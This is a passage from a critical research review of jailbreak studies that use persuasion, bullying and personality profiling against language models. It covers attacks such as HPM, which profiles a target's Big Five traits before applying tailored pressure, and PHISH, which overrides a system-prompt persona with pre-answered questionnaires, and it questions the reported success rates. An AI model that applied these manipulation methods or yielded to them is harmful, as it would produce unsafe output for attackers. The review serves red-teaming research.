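Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Persuasion*, tried to make the target persuade itself. Their attack, Persu-Agent, asks open questions that lead the target to produce its own reasons for helping. It draws on a psychological theory that persuasion depends less on a message than on what the recipient thinks in response. Persu-Agent averaged an 84% success rate across five small or inexpensive models from 2024, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, compared with 73% for the best earlier method. Two judges had to agree on each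 success, which makes overcounting less likely. But the attack also tests each request in six scenarios, such as fiction and research, and softens its wording after a refusal, according to the longer paper, *Exploring Cognitive Vulnerabilities* (2025). Self-persuasion may therefore account for only part of the 84%.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) came close to testing whether knowledge of persuasion is what makes such attacks strong. In *PsychJail*, their attacker learned to choose among Zeng and colleagues' 40 persuasion techniques and averaged 87.29% on four small open models. TROJail, a comparable learned attacker with no persuasion vocabulary, averaged 86.23%. The difference of about one point is small enough to be chance.

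### What the pressure might be acting on

None of these experiments varied the target model's personality traits, so none can show that agreeableness causes a model to comply. Their results would look the same if every model responded to social framing for reasons unrelated to personality.

One such reason is that a persuasive prompt often carries information as well as pressure. A pharmacist may answer a doctor's question but not a stranger's because she has better grounds for thinking the doctor's question is proper, and she need not be an agreeable person to do so. *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B* (2026) roughly separates the two in a small medical model. Presenting a request as part of a legitimate task raised the ASR from 29.0% to as much as 53.1%. Merely insisting on an answer brought it to about 32%, which was not a statistically significant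 increase. This is only one model, but apparent legitimacy explains the pattern better than giving in to pressure does.

The results for individual principles don't point to agreeableness either. Praise and favours should work especially well on models with something like a human wish to please, but liking and reciprocity produced the smallest gains in Meincke and colleagues' 2026 experiment, about 7 points each. Reciprocity also came last for five of the six models that Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam tested. This evidence is weak because a principle's effect depends heavily on its wording, and Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles for that reason.

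The same problem affects attempts to infer a model's personality from the tactics that work on it. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam found that the ranking of the principles differed between models, and they called each model's ranking its "persuasive fingerprint", by analogy with the way people's personalities affect which appeals persuade them. But they did not measure the models' personalities, so they could not compare the fingerprints with them. In the 2025 experiment on GPT-4o mini, the ranking of most principles also changed from one request to another, so a difference between two models on one set of prompts may reflect the prompts.

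Feng and colleagues sketch a "psychological profile" for each of their four target models, but they call the profiles a conjecture. Their attacker chose which tactics to use and when, so a tactic it saved for later turns was tried only on requests for which earlier tactics had failed. Such a tactic would look weak even if it worked as well as the others.

Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan in an interview that models are more likely to comply when told that people in a survey said they should, but that a survey of AIs has no effect. This is one hint that the social content of a prompt matters in itself. Both prompts are equally explicit about what the user wants, so the difference fits social imitation better than competing objectives. However, Meincke and Shapiro gave no figures, and the difference may also arise because a survey of people is better evidence that a request is acceptable.

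## An attack matched to the target's measured personality

Unlike those experiments, Liu and Lin's attack, Human-like Psychological Manipulation (HPM), measures the target's personality before applying any pressure. Liu and Lin argue that persuasive rewording treats every model the same way, and that an attacker who first learns how a particular model tends to behave can choose pressure that suits it.

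The attack begins with harmless open questions. A GPT-4 judge reads the target's answers and scores each Big Five trait on a scale with a midpoint of 3. HPM then keeps only the trait with the most extreme score,

$$d^{*}=\arg\max_{d}\,|V_d-3|$$

where $V_d$ is the score for trait $d$. It looks that trait up in a table, compiled in advance, of how well each kind of pressure has worked on models that show it, and takes the best. The kinds of pressure fall into three broad families, aimed at the target's confidence in what it knows, its deference to others, or its apparent emotions. An attacker model, usually GPT-4o, breaks the chosen approach into steps and pursues them over several turns. It fits each message to the conversation so far and makes the harmful request at the end.

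This rule discards most of the profile. Suppose a model scores 4.4 for agreeableness and 4.3 for conscientiousness. HPM would target only its agreeableness, though slightly different questions might have put conscientiousness first. The rule may also pick the same trait for most models in their default state, since most of the nine that Shao and colleagues profiled scored high on agreeableness. If agreeableness is the most extreme trait of nearly every target, an attacker could skip the questions and use the same pressure each time.

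It is also unclear what the questions measure. Some specify the tone or level of detail of the answer, and the judge then scores the answer for that same quality. A model can get the score by doing as asked, so the profile partly measures instruction-following. Liu and Lin also assume that a model with a high agreeableness score will comply under social pressure, which is the point in dispute. Han and colleagues found that agreeableness barely predicted whether a model gave in to a user's opinion, although they used questionnaires rather than judged answers. Liu and Lin acknowledge that the Big Five is only a working approximation for models, which may have weaknesses that correspond to no human trait.

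### The main success rates

Liu and Lin tested HPM on 100 harmful requests from *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark, against five targets that newer models have since overtaken. A GPT-4 judge decided whether the target's reply to the final request was unsafe. They compared HPM with four attacks that do no profiling:

- PAP (persuasive adversarial prompts), the rewording method of Zeng and colleagues
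- Chain of Attack (CoA), which hides its aim and escalates over several turns
- PAIR, the prompt-revising attack
- AutoDAN, which evolves the wording of a prompt by genetic search

The last column below recalculates each average from the five rates beside it.

| Attack | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2-Flash | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-V3 | Reported average | Recalculated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
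| HPM | 90.8% | 89.5% | 77.7% | 94.5% | 96.8% | 88.1% | 89.9% |
| PAP | 87.8% | 86.9% | 71.5% | 91.4% | 90.7% | 87.4% | 85.7% |
| CoA | 70.9% | 67.4% | 71.5% | 76.9% | 77.8% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| PAIR | 55.8% | 53.5% | 50.1% | 57.3% | 58.9% | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| AutoDAN | 40.2% | 38.5% | 37.5% | 46.3% | 41.7% | 40.8% | 40.8% |

The reported averages for the two leading attacks don't match the individual rates in the same rows. HPM leads PAP by 0.7 points in the reported averages, but by 4.2 when the averages are calculated from the individual rates. HPM's reported average of 88.1% is the paper's headline result and appears in its abstract and conclusion. A later table gives the same average for HPM against targets protected by one of the defences, so Liu and Lin may have copied it from the wrong row.

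PAP's average would be right if its rate on Gemini were 80.3% instead of the printed 71.5%. The printed rate is the same as CoA's on Gemini, the only tie in the table, though this could be coincidence. If the true rate is 80.3%, PAP beat HPM on that model.

A third discrepancy concerns GPT-4o-mini. The table of defence tests lists HPM's undefended success rate as 86.9% rather than 89.5%. PAP's rate in the main table is also 86.9%, so if the lower figure for HPM is correct, the two attacks tied on this model.

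The decimals are also odd. One conversation for each of 100 requests gives a whole-number percentage, so the average of three such runs must end in .0, .3 or .7. Liu and Lin describe their results for assigned personalities as averages of three runs, yet 15 of the 18 figures for HPM end in some other digit. Each run may have included several conversations per request, but they don't mention this, and readers can't calculate the right standard error without the number of conversations. HPM led PAP on all five models, but if each rate came from 100 independent conversations, none of those leads would exceed two standard errors.

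Some of these rates may also depend heavily on the judge. *JailbreakBench* found that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on more than 90% of 300 labelled examples, but a judge's agreement with humans can vary with the answers it scores. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, compared a judge based on GPT-4.1-mini with human labels and found especially poor agreement on answers from DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B. When two newer judges scored those two models, their success rates differed by about 30%. HPM did best against larger models from the same two families, and Liu and Lin report no comparison of their judge with human labels.

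Other researchers have reported very different success rates for the attacks in the table. On *JailbreakBench* requests, Feng and colleagues recorded rates of 0% to 18% for CoA on four small open models, compared with 67% to 78% here. They used a different judge and counted an answer as harmful only if the judge was at least 90% confident. Nguyen and colleagues ran a five-technique version of PAP on Qwen3-8B, which is smaller than the Qwen3 model Liu and Lin attacked. Its success rate was 68% when they searched for refusal phrases, 36% with a judge that assesses content, and 2% with a trained classifier, compared with Liu and Lin's 91.4%. The models, requests and numbers of attempts all differed, so these results don't refute the table, but they do mean that 89.9% is the result of this particular test and not a general success rate for profiled attacks.

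Liu and Lin caution that they could not tell from outside whether HPM had overcome a closed model's own training or only evaded separate filters that the company may run around the model.

### What an assigned personality changed

Liu and Lin then gave three of the targets one of six personalities and repeated the attacks. Three personalities raise a single trait, and the other three are character types that combine two. The table shows HPM's success rates.

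| Personality of the target | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2-Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None assigned | 89.5% | 77.7% | 96.8% |
| High agreeableness | 95.4% | 88.7% | 99.2% |
| High openness | 90.5% | 78.9% | 97.1% |
| High neuroticism | 91.8% | 80.5% | 98.0% |
| Sycophant (high agreeableness, high neuroticism) | 96.5% | 90.2% | 99.5% |
| Perfectionist (high conscientiousness, high neuroticism) | 91.5% | 81.3% | 96.8% |
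| Machiavellian (low agreeableness, high extraversion) | 85.1% | 72.4% | 95.2% |

Agreeable targets complied most often, and the one disagreeable type least often. The high-openness row is a rough control. If any persona weakened refusal by making the prompt unlike those in safety training, an open-minded persona should have done so too, but it raised HPM's success rate by at most 1.2 points. In this experiment, then, the effect depended on which traits the persona had.

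The table can't show that low agreeableness protects a model. No condition lowers agreeableness alone, and the Machiavellian type also raises extraversion. Liu and Lin can't subtract the effect of extraversion, because no condition raises only that trait. A Machiavellian character may also be on guard against manipulation for reasons that a low agreeableness score doesn't capture.

The size of the effect on GPT-4o-mini depends on which default rate is correct. If the default rate is 89.5%, high agreeableness raises it by 5.9 points and the Machiavellian type lowers it by 4.4. If it is 86.9%, the rise is 8.5 points and the drop is 1.8, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

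The next table shows how attacks not matched to any personality fared under the same personalities, as a change from the default state in percentage points. This comparison helps show whether matching matters.

| Attack | High agreeableness: GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2-Flash | DeepSeek-V3 | Machiavellian: GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2-Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPM | +5.9 | +11.0 | +2.4 | −4.4 | −5.3 | −1.6 |
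| PAP | +5.3 | +13.8 | +5.1 | −9.4 | −2.6 | −9.5 |
| CoA | +7.7 | +6.9 | +5.8 | −4.6 | −6.3 | −6.4 |
| PAIR | +5.7 | +4.7 | +5.2 | −5.4 | −4.6 | −6.6 |
| AutoDAN | +4.1 | +3.5 | +6.8 | −3.3 | −3.7 | −2.7 |

All five attacks did better against highly agreeable targets on every model, and all did worse against the Machiavellian type. On GPT-4o-mini, high agreeableness added between 4 and 8 points to each attack, and HPM's gain was close to the middle of that range. AutoDAN is the most informative case because it did better against agreeable targets even though it searches for effective wording and is not designed to apply social pressure. The simplest explanation is that telling these models to be agreeable makes them more compliant in general, so an attacker benefits without knowing about the persona.

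The results are less clear in log-odds. On GPT-4o-mini, high agreeableness shifted the log-odds towards compliance by about 0.2 for AutoDAN and PAIR, 0.4 for CoA, 0.6 for PAP and 0.9 for HPM. On this scale, an agreeable persona does seem to help persuasive attacks more than the others. This is not clear evidence for profiling, though, because PAP also benefits, and on Gemini the shifts for PAP and HPM were almost the same (both about 0.8). Small percentage changes near 100% also produce large shifts in log-odds. HPM's largest shift, about 1.4, was on DeepSeek, where the rise from 96.8% to 99.2% amounts to only two or three requests out of 100.

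Matching should help most against a target that resists ordinary persuasion. Liu and Lin make this argument themselves. They say that PAP falters against the Machiavellian type because it uses the same generic persuasion on everyone, while HPM adapts. Two of the three models fit. On GPT-4o-mini HPM's lead over PAP grew from 2.6 points in the default state to 7.6 against the Machiavellian type, and on DeepSeek from 6.1 to 14.0. On Gemini the lead shrank from 6.2 to 3.5. (If PAP's default rate on Gemini was really 80.3%, the lead grew there as well, from a deficit of 2.6. The possible misprint would hurt HPM's main result but help the case for matching.)

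DeepSeek's 14-point gap is probably the strongest support for matching in these data. On GPT-4o-mini, however, HPM held up no better than the unprofiled attacks other than PAP. The Machiavellian persona lowered HPM's score by 4.4 points, CoA's by 4.6 and AutoDAN's by 3.3. HPM's larger lead over PAP on that model therefore reflects PAP's unusual weakness at least as much as any special strength in HPM.

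The six personalities fall in exactly the same order in all nine pairings of an attack (CoA, PAIR or AutoDAN) with one of the three models. About half of the gaps between neighbouring personalities are under two points, while the standard deviations between runs are mostly between one and two and a half points. Using the same 100 requests throughout would make the order steadier, but it is still more regular than such noisy measurements would normally produce, so the results need to be replicated.

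### Taking the profiling away

Liu and Lin also removed parts of HPM to see what each contributed. Averaged over the sycophant, the perfectionist and the Machiavellian, the full attack succeeded 88% of the time. The rate fell to 73% when fixed scripts replaced the planner, and to about 53% when random or fixed strategies replaced the profiling. AutoDAN succeeded about 39% of the time. Liu and Lin conclude that the weaknesses are specific to traits and that an attacker needs the profile to find them.

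The results for PAP and CoA make it hard to accept that doing without a profile lowers an attack's success rate by 35 points. Neither attack profiles its target, yet on GPT-4o-mini PAP succeeded against the same three types 95.1%, 84.3% and 77.5% of the time, an average of 85.6%. CoA averaged 69.5%.

Liu and Lin don't name the target model in this part of the paper, so the comparison is inexact. AutoDAN's 39% is closest to its average on GPT-4o-mini, but the full attack's 88% is about three points below its average on that model. A different choice of model wouldn't support the conclusion either, because PAP's average over the three types was 77.3% on Gemini and 88.6% on DeepSeek, both far above 53%.

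The more likely explanation is that HPM uses worse tactics without its profile. A fairer control would always use whichever tactic works best on average across all personalities. The full attack's lead over that control would show how much the profile adds. The closest available estimate is HPM's lead over PAP on these three types, which averages 5.4 points on GPT-4o-mini, 4.0 on Gemini and 8.6 on DeepSeek. That lead also includes whatever HPM gains from holding a conversation instead of sending a single rewritten request.

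The original PAP may also find a technique that suits the target without a personality profile, because Zeng and colleagues let it keep trying techniques. If so, a profile would mainly reduce the number of attempts, and the number of messages needed per success would measure that benefit better than the final success rate. An attacker could also learn what works on a particular model by trial and error, as Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam did without personality scores.

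The figure for planning is easier to believe, since fixed scripts can't respond to a refusal. But a high success rate doesn't require long conversations, at least on weaker targets. Feng and colleagues trained an attacker that also works without a personality profile. It could use up to five turns, but between 63% and 71% of requests succeeded on the first message, depending on the model. The training rewarded early success, so this shows what a practised attacker can do, not how conversations usually go.

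Liu and Lin knew which traits each target with an assigned personality was supposed to have, so they could have tested the profiling step directly by checking whether HPM's questions recovered those traits. They report only success rates for these conditions. If HPM often misread the assigned personality and still succeeded, the match between pressure and personality could not explain its success.

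### The Policy Corruption Score

Liu and Lin argue that HPM not only gets harmful answers but also corrupts the target's values and makes it doubt its own judgement. To support this, they devised the Policy Corruption Score, which is based on the target's answers to 140 further questions, 20 for each of seven kinds of behaviour. GPT-4 wrote the questions, which present ethically doubtful situations in fields such as finance and software engineering. A GPT-4 judge rated the answers from 0 to 5.

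Three of the seven scores concern openness to influence: compliance, trustfulness and recklessness. Two concern safety: breaking the principle of avoiding harm, and "value system drift", a shift from concern for everyone towards the pursuit of power. The last two are self-doubt and confusion. HPM scored higher than the other four attacks on all seven, for all three models tested. These are some of the results for DeepSeek-V3:

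| Attack | Compliance | Harm principle violation | Value system drift | Self-doubt | Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPM | 4.12 | 4.20 | 3.33 | 3.45 | 3.70 |
| PAP | 2.58 | 2.55 | 1.70 | 2.05 | 1.92 |
| CoA | 2.22 | 2.30 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.41 |
| PAIR | 1.70 | 1.53 | 1.01 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| AutoDAN | 1.41 | 1.20 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.63 |

HPM changes what the target writes much more than the other attacks do. The length of the conversation doesn't fully explain the difference, because CoA also takes several turns. The scores don't depend on a powerful attacker, either. With the small GPT-4o-mini as the attacker, DeepSeek-V3 reached 4.5 for compliance.

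The scores don't support calling this a change of values, because the 0-to-5 scale measures how strong the evidence is that a behaviour appears in the answer. A 5 for self-doubt means that the answer unmistakably expresses doubt. Liu and Lin have no separate measurement of whether the model has come to distrust its knowledge. The printed instructions for the judge also use a scale from 1 to 10, which doesn't match the 0-to-5 scale. The table has no row for models that weren't attacked, so it's impossible to say how much of any score the attack produced.

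A model can express self-doubt just by continuing a conversation plausibly. Some of HPM's tactics try to make the target question itself, and the plausible continuation is to write as someone who has started to waver. The resulting expressions of doubt show that the tactic shaped the text, as intended. Chatting with a model also leaves its weights unchanged, so in a new conversation with no stored memory of the old one, the model starts from the same state as before, unlike a person whose values had been worn down.

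The effect could still do harm, because an assistant that works through a long task in one conversation could carry the attacker's framing into every later step. To test how far the change reaches, researchers could ask the model unrelated moral questions in the same conversation, with and without an instruction to drop any role. They could then compare its answers with those of an unattacked model after an equally long harmless exchange. If the answers returned to normal once the model dropped the role, it had been playing a part, whereas answers that stayed altered would greatly strengthen the case for a deeper change, at least for the length of the conversation.

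Liu and Lin define confusion as a marked loss of coherence, relevance and consistency in the target's output, and HPM's confusion scores are between 3.0 and 3.7 on the three models. They present this as a sign of how deeply the attack works, but it could equally be a reason to doubt the headline success rate of 89.9%. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks which suppress refusal often make the answers worse, and a judge that checks only whether a reply is unsafe will count a muddled answer as a success. Someone who wanted usable instructions might therefore get them from HPM less often than the headline rate suggests.

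## Conversations in which the target is given a personality

Xu, Sanghi and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Bullying the Machine*, also assigned personalities to their targets, but their main finding on agreeableness is the opposite of Liu and Lin's. An attacker model insulted, mocked, guilt-tripped or threatened each target over five turns. Targets with lowered agreeableness gave more unsafe answers than targets in their default state, and those with raised agreeableness gave fewer.

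The main targets were four open models that newer ones have since overtaken: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-14B and Qwen-3-32B. Each took on 11 personas, which were its default state and ten set by short descriptions that each raised or lowered one Big Five trait. The attacker, also Mistral-7B, used one of nine bullying tactics or, as a control, just repeated the harmful request. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled the target's replies, and a conversation counted as a failure if any reply was labelled unsafe. Each target went through 16,500 conversations, with three runs of every combination of 50 AdvBench requests, 11 personas and 10 tactics (counting the control). Another 2,750 conversations per target used five requests for help with serious crimes.

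Lowering conscientiousness and raising extraversion also increased the unsafe rate on both sets of requests, and the opposite changes reduced it. Neuroticism and openness mattered less. Xu and colleagues point out that psychologists have linked low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high extraversion in people to greater vulnerability to bullying. The parallel is loose, because a disagreeable person may be bullied without doing what the bullies demand.

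The contrast was greatest on the five crimes. Averaged over the four targets, bullying raised the default persona's unsafe rate by up to 36 percentage points, depending on the tactic. Compared with the unbullied default model, the highly agreeable persona's rate was at most 3 points higher under any tactic, while the disagreeable persona's was 15 to 46 points higher.

These figures also help test matching, because they cover every combination of tactic and persona. The ranking of tactics changed from one persona to another. One kind of pressure added 6 points on the default persona, ranking seventh of the ten tactics, but added 30 points on another persona, ranking first. Differences in starting rates don't easily explain a gap that large, even in log-odds. This favours matching, but it is the most extreme case in a table of 110 averages, each from only five requests, so it needs to be repeated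 on new requests.

### The effect changes direction between models

Xu and colleagues then ran a larger test with all 520 AdvBench requests and a fifth target, Gemma-3-27B (listed as 14B in their results table). They compared plain repetition with ridicule, one of the tactics that had worked best. The table shows the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply.

| Target model | Repetition: default | Low agreeableness | Low conscientiousness | Ridicule: default | Low agreeableness | Low conscientiousness |
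|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.12% | 11.35% | 13.46% | 43.08% | 54.23% | 44.42% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.33% | 59.00% | 60.67% | 30.00% | 23.46% | 34.81% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 40.96% | 39.81% | 38.27% | 7.88% | 16.73% | 19.62% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.38% | 3.27% | 19.62% | 53.08% | 43.65% | 52.12% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.04% | 4.23% | 37.50% | 50.77% | 56.15% | 52.50% |

Lowering agreeableness raised the unsafe rate in six of the ten comparisons and reduced it in four. Under repetition, Llama's rate rose from 2.12% to 11.35%, while Gemma's fell from 49.04% to 4.23%. Under ridicule, Llama's rate rose by 11 points, while Qwen-3's fell by 9. Chance doesn't explain the drops for Gemma and Qwen-3. With 520 requests, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so Qwen-3's drop is about three standard errors and Gemma's is far larger.

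Averaged over the five models, low agreeableness lowered the unsafe rate by 3 points under repetition and raised it by 2 under ridicule, so on this evidence it has no general effect in either direction. The evidence for a general effect is stronger for low conscientiousness. It raised the unsafe rate in seven of the ten comparisons, and the average increase was 7 points under repetition and 4 under ridicule.

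The results for Llama don't suggest that pressure brings out a weakness in the disagreeable persona, either. The persona added 9 points under repetition and 11 under ridicule, but its effect in log-odds was larger when the attacker merely repeated the request (about 1.8) than when the attacker used ridicule (about 0.4).

Ridicule itself had no consistent effect. It raised the default rate from 2% to 43% on Llama and from under 1% to 53% on Qwen-3, but cut it from 41% to 8% on Qwen-2.5. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of the persona effect varies with the model and tactic, and suggest that some combinations could serve as a defence. Their abstract presents low agreeableness as a weakness without that qualification.

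The larger test did not include raised agreeableness, so the finding that it protects a model depends on the 50-request and five-request sets. The published rates for each persona in those sets are averages over all ten tactics or all four models, and averages can hide reversals like those in the table.

In the Mistral row, the three rates under repetition can't come from 520 conversations, since no whole number of failures out of 520 gives 59.00% or 60.67%. All three fit 300 conversations exactly, and the other 27 figures in the table fit 520. The two halves of the row may therefore come from different sets of requests, which would make Mistral's apparent resistance to ridicule unreliable.

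### What else the personas changed

The low-agreeableness description made the target fault-finding, cold, quarrelsome and sometimes rude. Llama Guard 3 checks for hate speech among other harms, so it might have flagged a rude refusal for its tone. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested the same classifier on 100 human-labelled answers. The classifier wrongly flagged 6 of the 50 harmless ones, and 9 of the 50 after another model had rewritten them as stories. The increase could easily be chance, but if it is real, the same effect could inflate the unsafe rates of role-playing targets.

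Tone alone probably has a small effect on the judge's verdicts. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added sentences that changed the tone of an answer but made no new claim. These flipped only about 1.7% of the newer Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts, though none of them were insults. The bullying results are more direct evidence. Under repetition, only 3.27% of conversations with the disagreeable Qwen-3 and 4.23% with the disagreeable Gemma contained a flagged reply, so the judge can't have been flagging rudeness very often. Ridicule may have provoked ruder replies, and small errors add up over five turns, so tone could still account for a few percentage points under ridicule.

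The role-play framing is harder to dismiss. The prompt described each target as a character in a role-playing game and listed its traits. The default targets apparently got no such instruction, so comparing a persona with the default mixes the effects of the trait and the game. Comparing two personas avoids this problem because both were playing the game. Under repetition, the disagreeable Gemma failed in 4% of conversations and the careless, disorganised one in 37.5%. The wording of the trait clearly mattered, but the table has no agreeable character to compare with the disagreeable one.

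Agreeableness is also hard to interpret because it combines traits that could have opposite effects. The description for high agreeableness made the target trusting and cooperative, which might help an attacker, but also considerate and kind to almost everyone, which is a reason not to help someone hurt others. A disagreeable character lacks both qualities, so it may resist being pushed around but may also care less about the people a harmful answer could hurt. The balance could easily differ between models and tactics. NUS Computing's *Bullying the Machine* (2025), a summary from the researchers' own university, offers another guess, that less agreeable models were quicker to bypass their safety rules when provoked. Researchers could test the first explanation by giving one persona the cooperative half of the description and another the kind half.

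Experiments on sycophancy give some reason not to treat it as a stand-in for jailbreak risk. *The Personality Illusion* found that telling a model to be agreeable did not change its sycophancy, but *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found a significant positive correlation between a persona's agreeableness and its sycophancy in 9 of 13 models. One of the strongest correlations, 0.87, was in Llama-3.1-8B. In the bullying study, lowering that model's agreeableness produced more unsafe answers. The model therefore seems more likely to go along with a user's opinion when its persona is agreeable, but more likely to answer a harmful request when its persona is disagreeable. The two experiments used different prompts and personas, so this comparison is only suggestive.

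Xu and colleagues tested whether the personas had taken effect by giving Llama-3.1-8B a Big Five questionnaire whose items differed from the persona descriptions. On a scale of 10 to 50, the model scored 38.7 for agreeableness by default, 49.0 with a persona meant to raise the trait and 11.3 with one meant to lower it. Scores for the other traits also moved in the intended directions. The researchers did not report this check for the other targets.

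The questionnaire also showed that changing one trait changed others. The disagreeable persona's conscientiousness fell from 42 to 32 and its neuroticism rose from 21.7 to 29.7, so part of its effect on safety could come from those traits. The persona with raised extraversion scored 47.7 for agreeableness, almost as high as the agreeable persona, yet it made targets less safe while the agreeable persona made them safer. Either extraversion outweighed agreeableness, or the agreeableness score is a poor guide to how a model responds to harmful requests.

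### A weak attacker and short replies

Xu and colleagues chose Mistral-7B as the attacker because it rarely refused to bully and stayed coherent in their early trials. It is a small model, and in some of the conversations they print, it loses track of its role and supplies the harmful material itself, which the target then comments on or extends. An unsafe label in such a conversation may mean only that the target accepted what the attacker had already written. A stronger attacker might draw more unsafe responses from every persona, or might change which personas look weakest.

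Each message was also limited to 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, so the judge often scored only the opening of an answer. A target that starts to comply within 75 words has violated its safety training, but it may not have given usable instructions. In one printed conversation, the disagreeable Llama refuses contemptuously, complies on the second turn, and by the fifth is scolding the attacker for asking. Any-turn scoring counts this as a failure, but final-turn scoring probably would not.

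### Does a longer conversation wear a model down?

The share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply rose steadily from the first turn to the fifth. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that pressure gradually erodes a model's safety. But the measure is cumulative, so it can't fall, and each extra turn is another chance for an unsafe reply. If that chance were a constant 5% per turn, the share would reach about 23% after five turns even if pressure had no lasting effect.

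To show erosion, researchers would need the failure rate at each turn among conversations that had been safe until then. A rising rate would suggest that pressure builds up, but the bullying tactics were designed to become harsher each turn, so the harsher wording could explain the rise instead of the length of the conversation. Feng and colleagues similarly warn that most of their own attack's successes came on the first turn, so the later turns provide little evidence about what persuaded the target.

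Without pressure, longer conversations seem to have the opposite effect on a model with a persona. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, from a vampire to an office manager, through more than 100 turns of harmless conversation. At ten points, they tested how the models would respond to a set of safe and unsafe questions. At the start, the characters answered more unsafe questions and refused more safe ones than the same models did with no persona. As the conversations went on, the characters refused more of the unsafe questions, until they refused about as many as the models with no persona.

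This probably happened because the persona faded. The characters' answers to personality questions also moved towards the default model's, and the persona faded faster in conversations made up of ordinary tasks than in interviews about the character. In the interviews, the models also refused more safe questions, so some of the extra caution was not useful. Larger models held their characters better, but the decline was still significant in the largest.

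The initial safety gap may be somewhat overstated, because the judge counted any reply without an explicit refusal as an answer. In one example, a character asked about shooting a politician interprets the question as being about exposing the politician's failings. The reply gives no harmful information, but it doesn't count as a refusal. Although these conversations were far longer than the five turns of the bullying study and involved different personas, they make it unlikely that length alone weakens refusal in a model with a persona. If the failure rate per turn did rise under bullying, the pressure is a better explanation than the number of turns.

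### Changing a personality through the conversation

An ordinary user can't edit a persona in the system prompt, but may be able to override it. In *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with PHISH (Persona Hijacking via Implicit Steering in History). The system prompt gives the model a personality and tells it to keep that personality even if a user tries to change it. Without telling the model to change, the attacker then sends a user message that contains 100 to 150 personality questions, already answered as someone with the opposite traits would.

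The researchers gave each model a personality questionnaire before and after the attack and measured the change with a score called the Successful Trait Influence Rate (STIR):

$$\text{STIR}=\frac{100}{4\,|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}}\max\bigl(0,\;d_i\,(P_{\text{post},i}-P_{\text{pre},i})\bigr)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of traits the attacker wants to change and $|\mathcal{T}|$ is their number. $P_{\text{pre},i}$ and $P_{\text{post},i}$ are the scores for trait $i$ before and after the attack, on a scale from 1 to 5, and $d_i$ is +1 if the attacker wants to raise the trait and −1 if the attacker wants to lower it. The largest possible change is 4 points, so a model whose agreeableness falls from 4.6 to 1.8 has a STIR of 70% for that trait. Changes in the wrong direction count as zero.

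Sandhan and colleagues compared PHISH with eight other methods on eight models and three questionnaires. The table shows the results for the Big Five Inventory. One of the other methods, which fills the message with unrelated text, serves as a control and has its own column.

| Model | PHISH | Best other method | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.9% | 89.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 79.3% | 71.9% | 2.8% |
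| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 82.3% | 82.2% | 3.4% |
| o3-mini | 76.7% | 91.3% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.6% | 92.5% | 1.2% |
| Llama4-Maverick | 69.8% | 80.6% | 1.7% |
| MedGemma-27B | 70.8% | 72.1% | 1.7% |
| ChatHaruhi | 45.0% | 54.3% | 6.9% |

A user's message can clearly change how these models describe themselves, but a long message of unrelated text doesn't have this effect. PHISH was the strongest method in only 10 of the 24 combinations of model and questionnaire. Most of the methods that beat it use explicit instructions to take on a new personality, sometimes in disguised text. ChatHaruhi, a model trained to play fixed characters, was least affected by PHISH.

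The high scores may partly reflect copying. The attack consists of answered personality questions, and the test consists of more personality questions, so a model can score highly by continuing the pattern. In one test on four models, extraversion questions with low-extraversion answers changed extraversion greatly, but agreeableness questions with disagreeable answers produced a STIR of only 1–10% for extraversion. If the model had taken on a generally cold personality, the effect on extraversion should have been larger. Yet when the researchers changed extraversion directly, the other traits moved with it, and more closely than they do in people. These results are hard to reconcile, and it remains unclear how much the attack changes beyond answers to similar questions.

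Realistic situations provide a better test than the questionnaire. Sandhan and colleagues gave four of the models between 30 and 45 scenarios in tutoring, mental health support and customer service, and had people and GPT-5 rate the trait that each reply expressed. The human and GPT-5 ratings agreed closely (correlation 0.87). The highest STIR was about 30%, for Claude-3.5-Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, which both exceeded 80% on the questionnaire. A STIR of 30% is an average change of 1.2 points on the five-point scale, which users could notice. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 stops being courteous to a sarcastic customer and proposes to fight back. In another, Claude's reply to a student who has gone off topic hardly changes.

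In tests of every Big Five trait except agreeableness, GPT-4o's targeted trait also moved further with each turn. Each turn added five more answered questions, so the increase may come from the number of examples rather than the number of turns. The content of a conversation evidently matters more than its length, since ordinary conversation made personas fade towards the default in the experiments by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, whereas these answered questions pushed them towards the opposite personality.

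The PHISH study has "jailbreaking" in its title but tested only personality change. It included no harmful requests, and Sandhan and colleagues told their GPT-5 judge to ignore safety when scoring replies. They were concerned with harm to the company that deployed the model, for example when its support bot turns hostile to customers. The results don't show whether a model given a new personality this way would also refuse less. The bullying study suggests that the answer would vary, since the same disagreeable persona that made Llama less safe made Gemma much safer under plain repetition. A direct test would send harmful requests after the personality change and compare the refusals with those after an equally long set of neutral questions and answers.

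## The same attack under different system-prompt personalities

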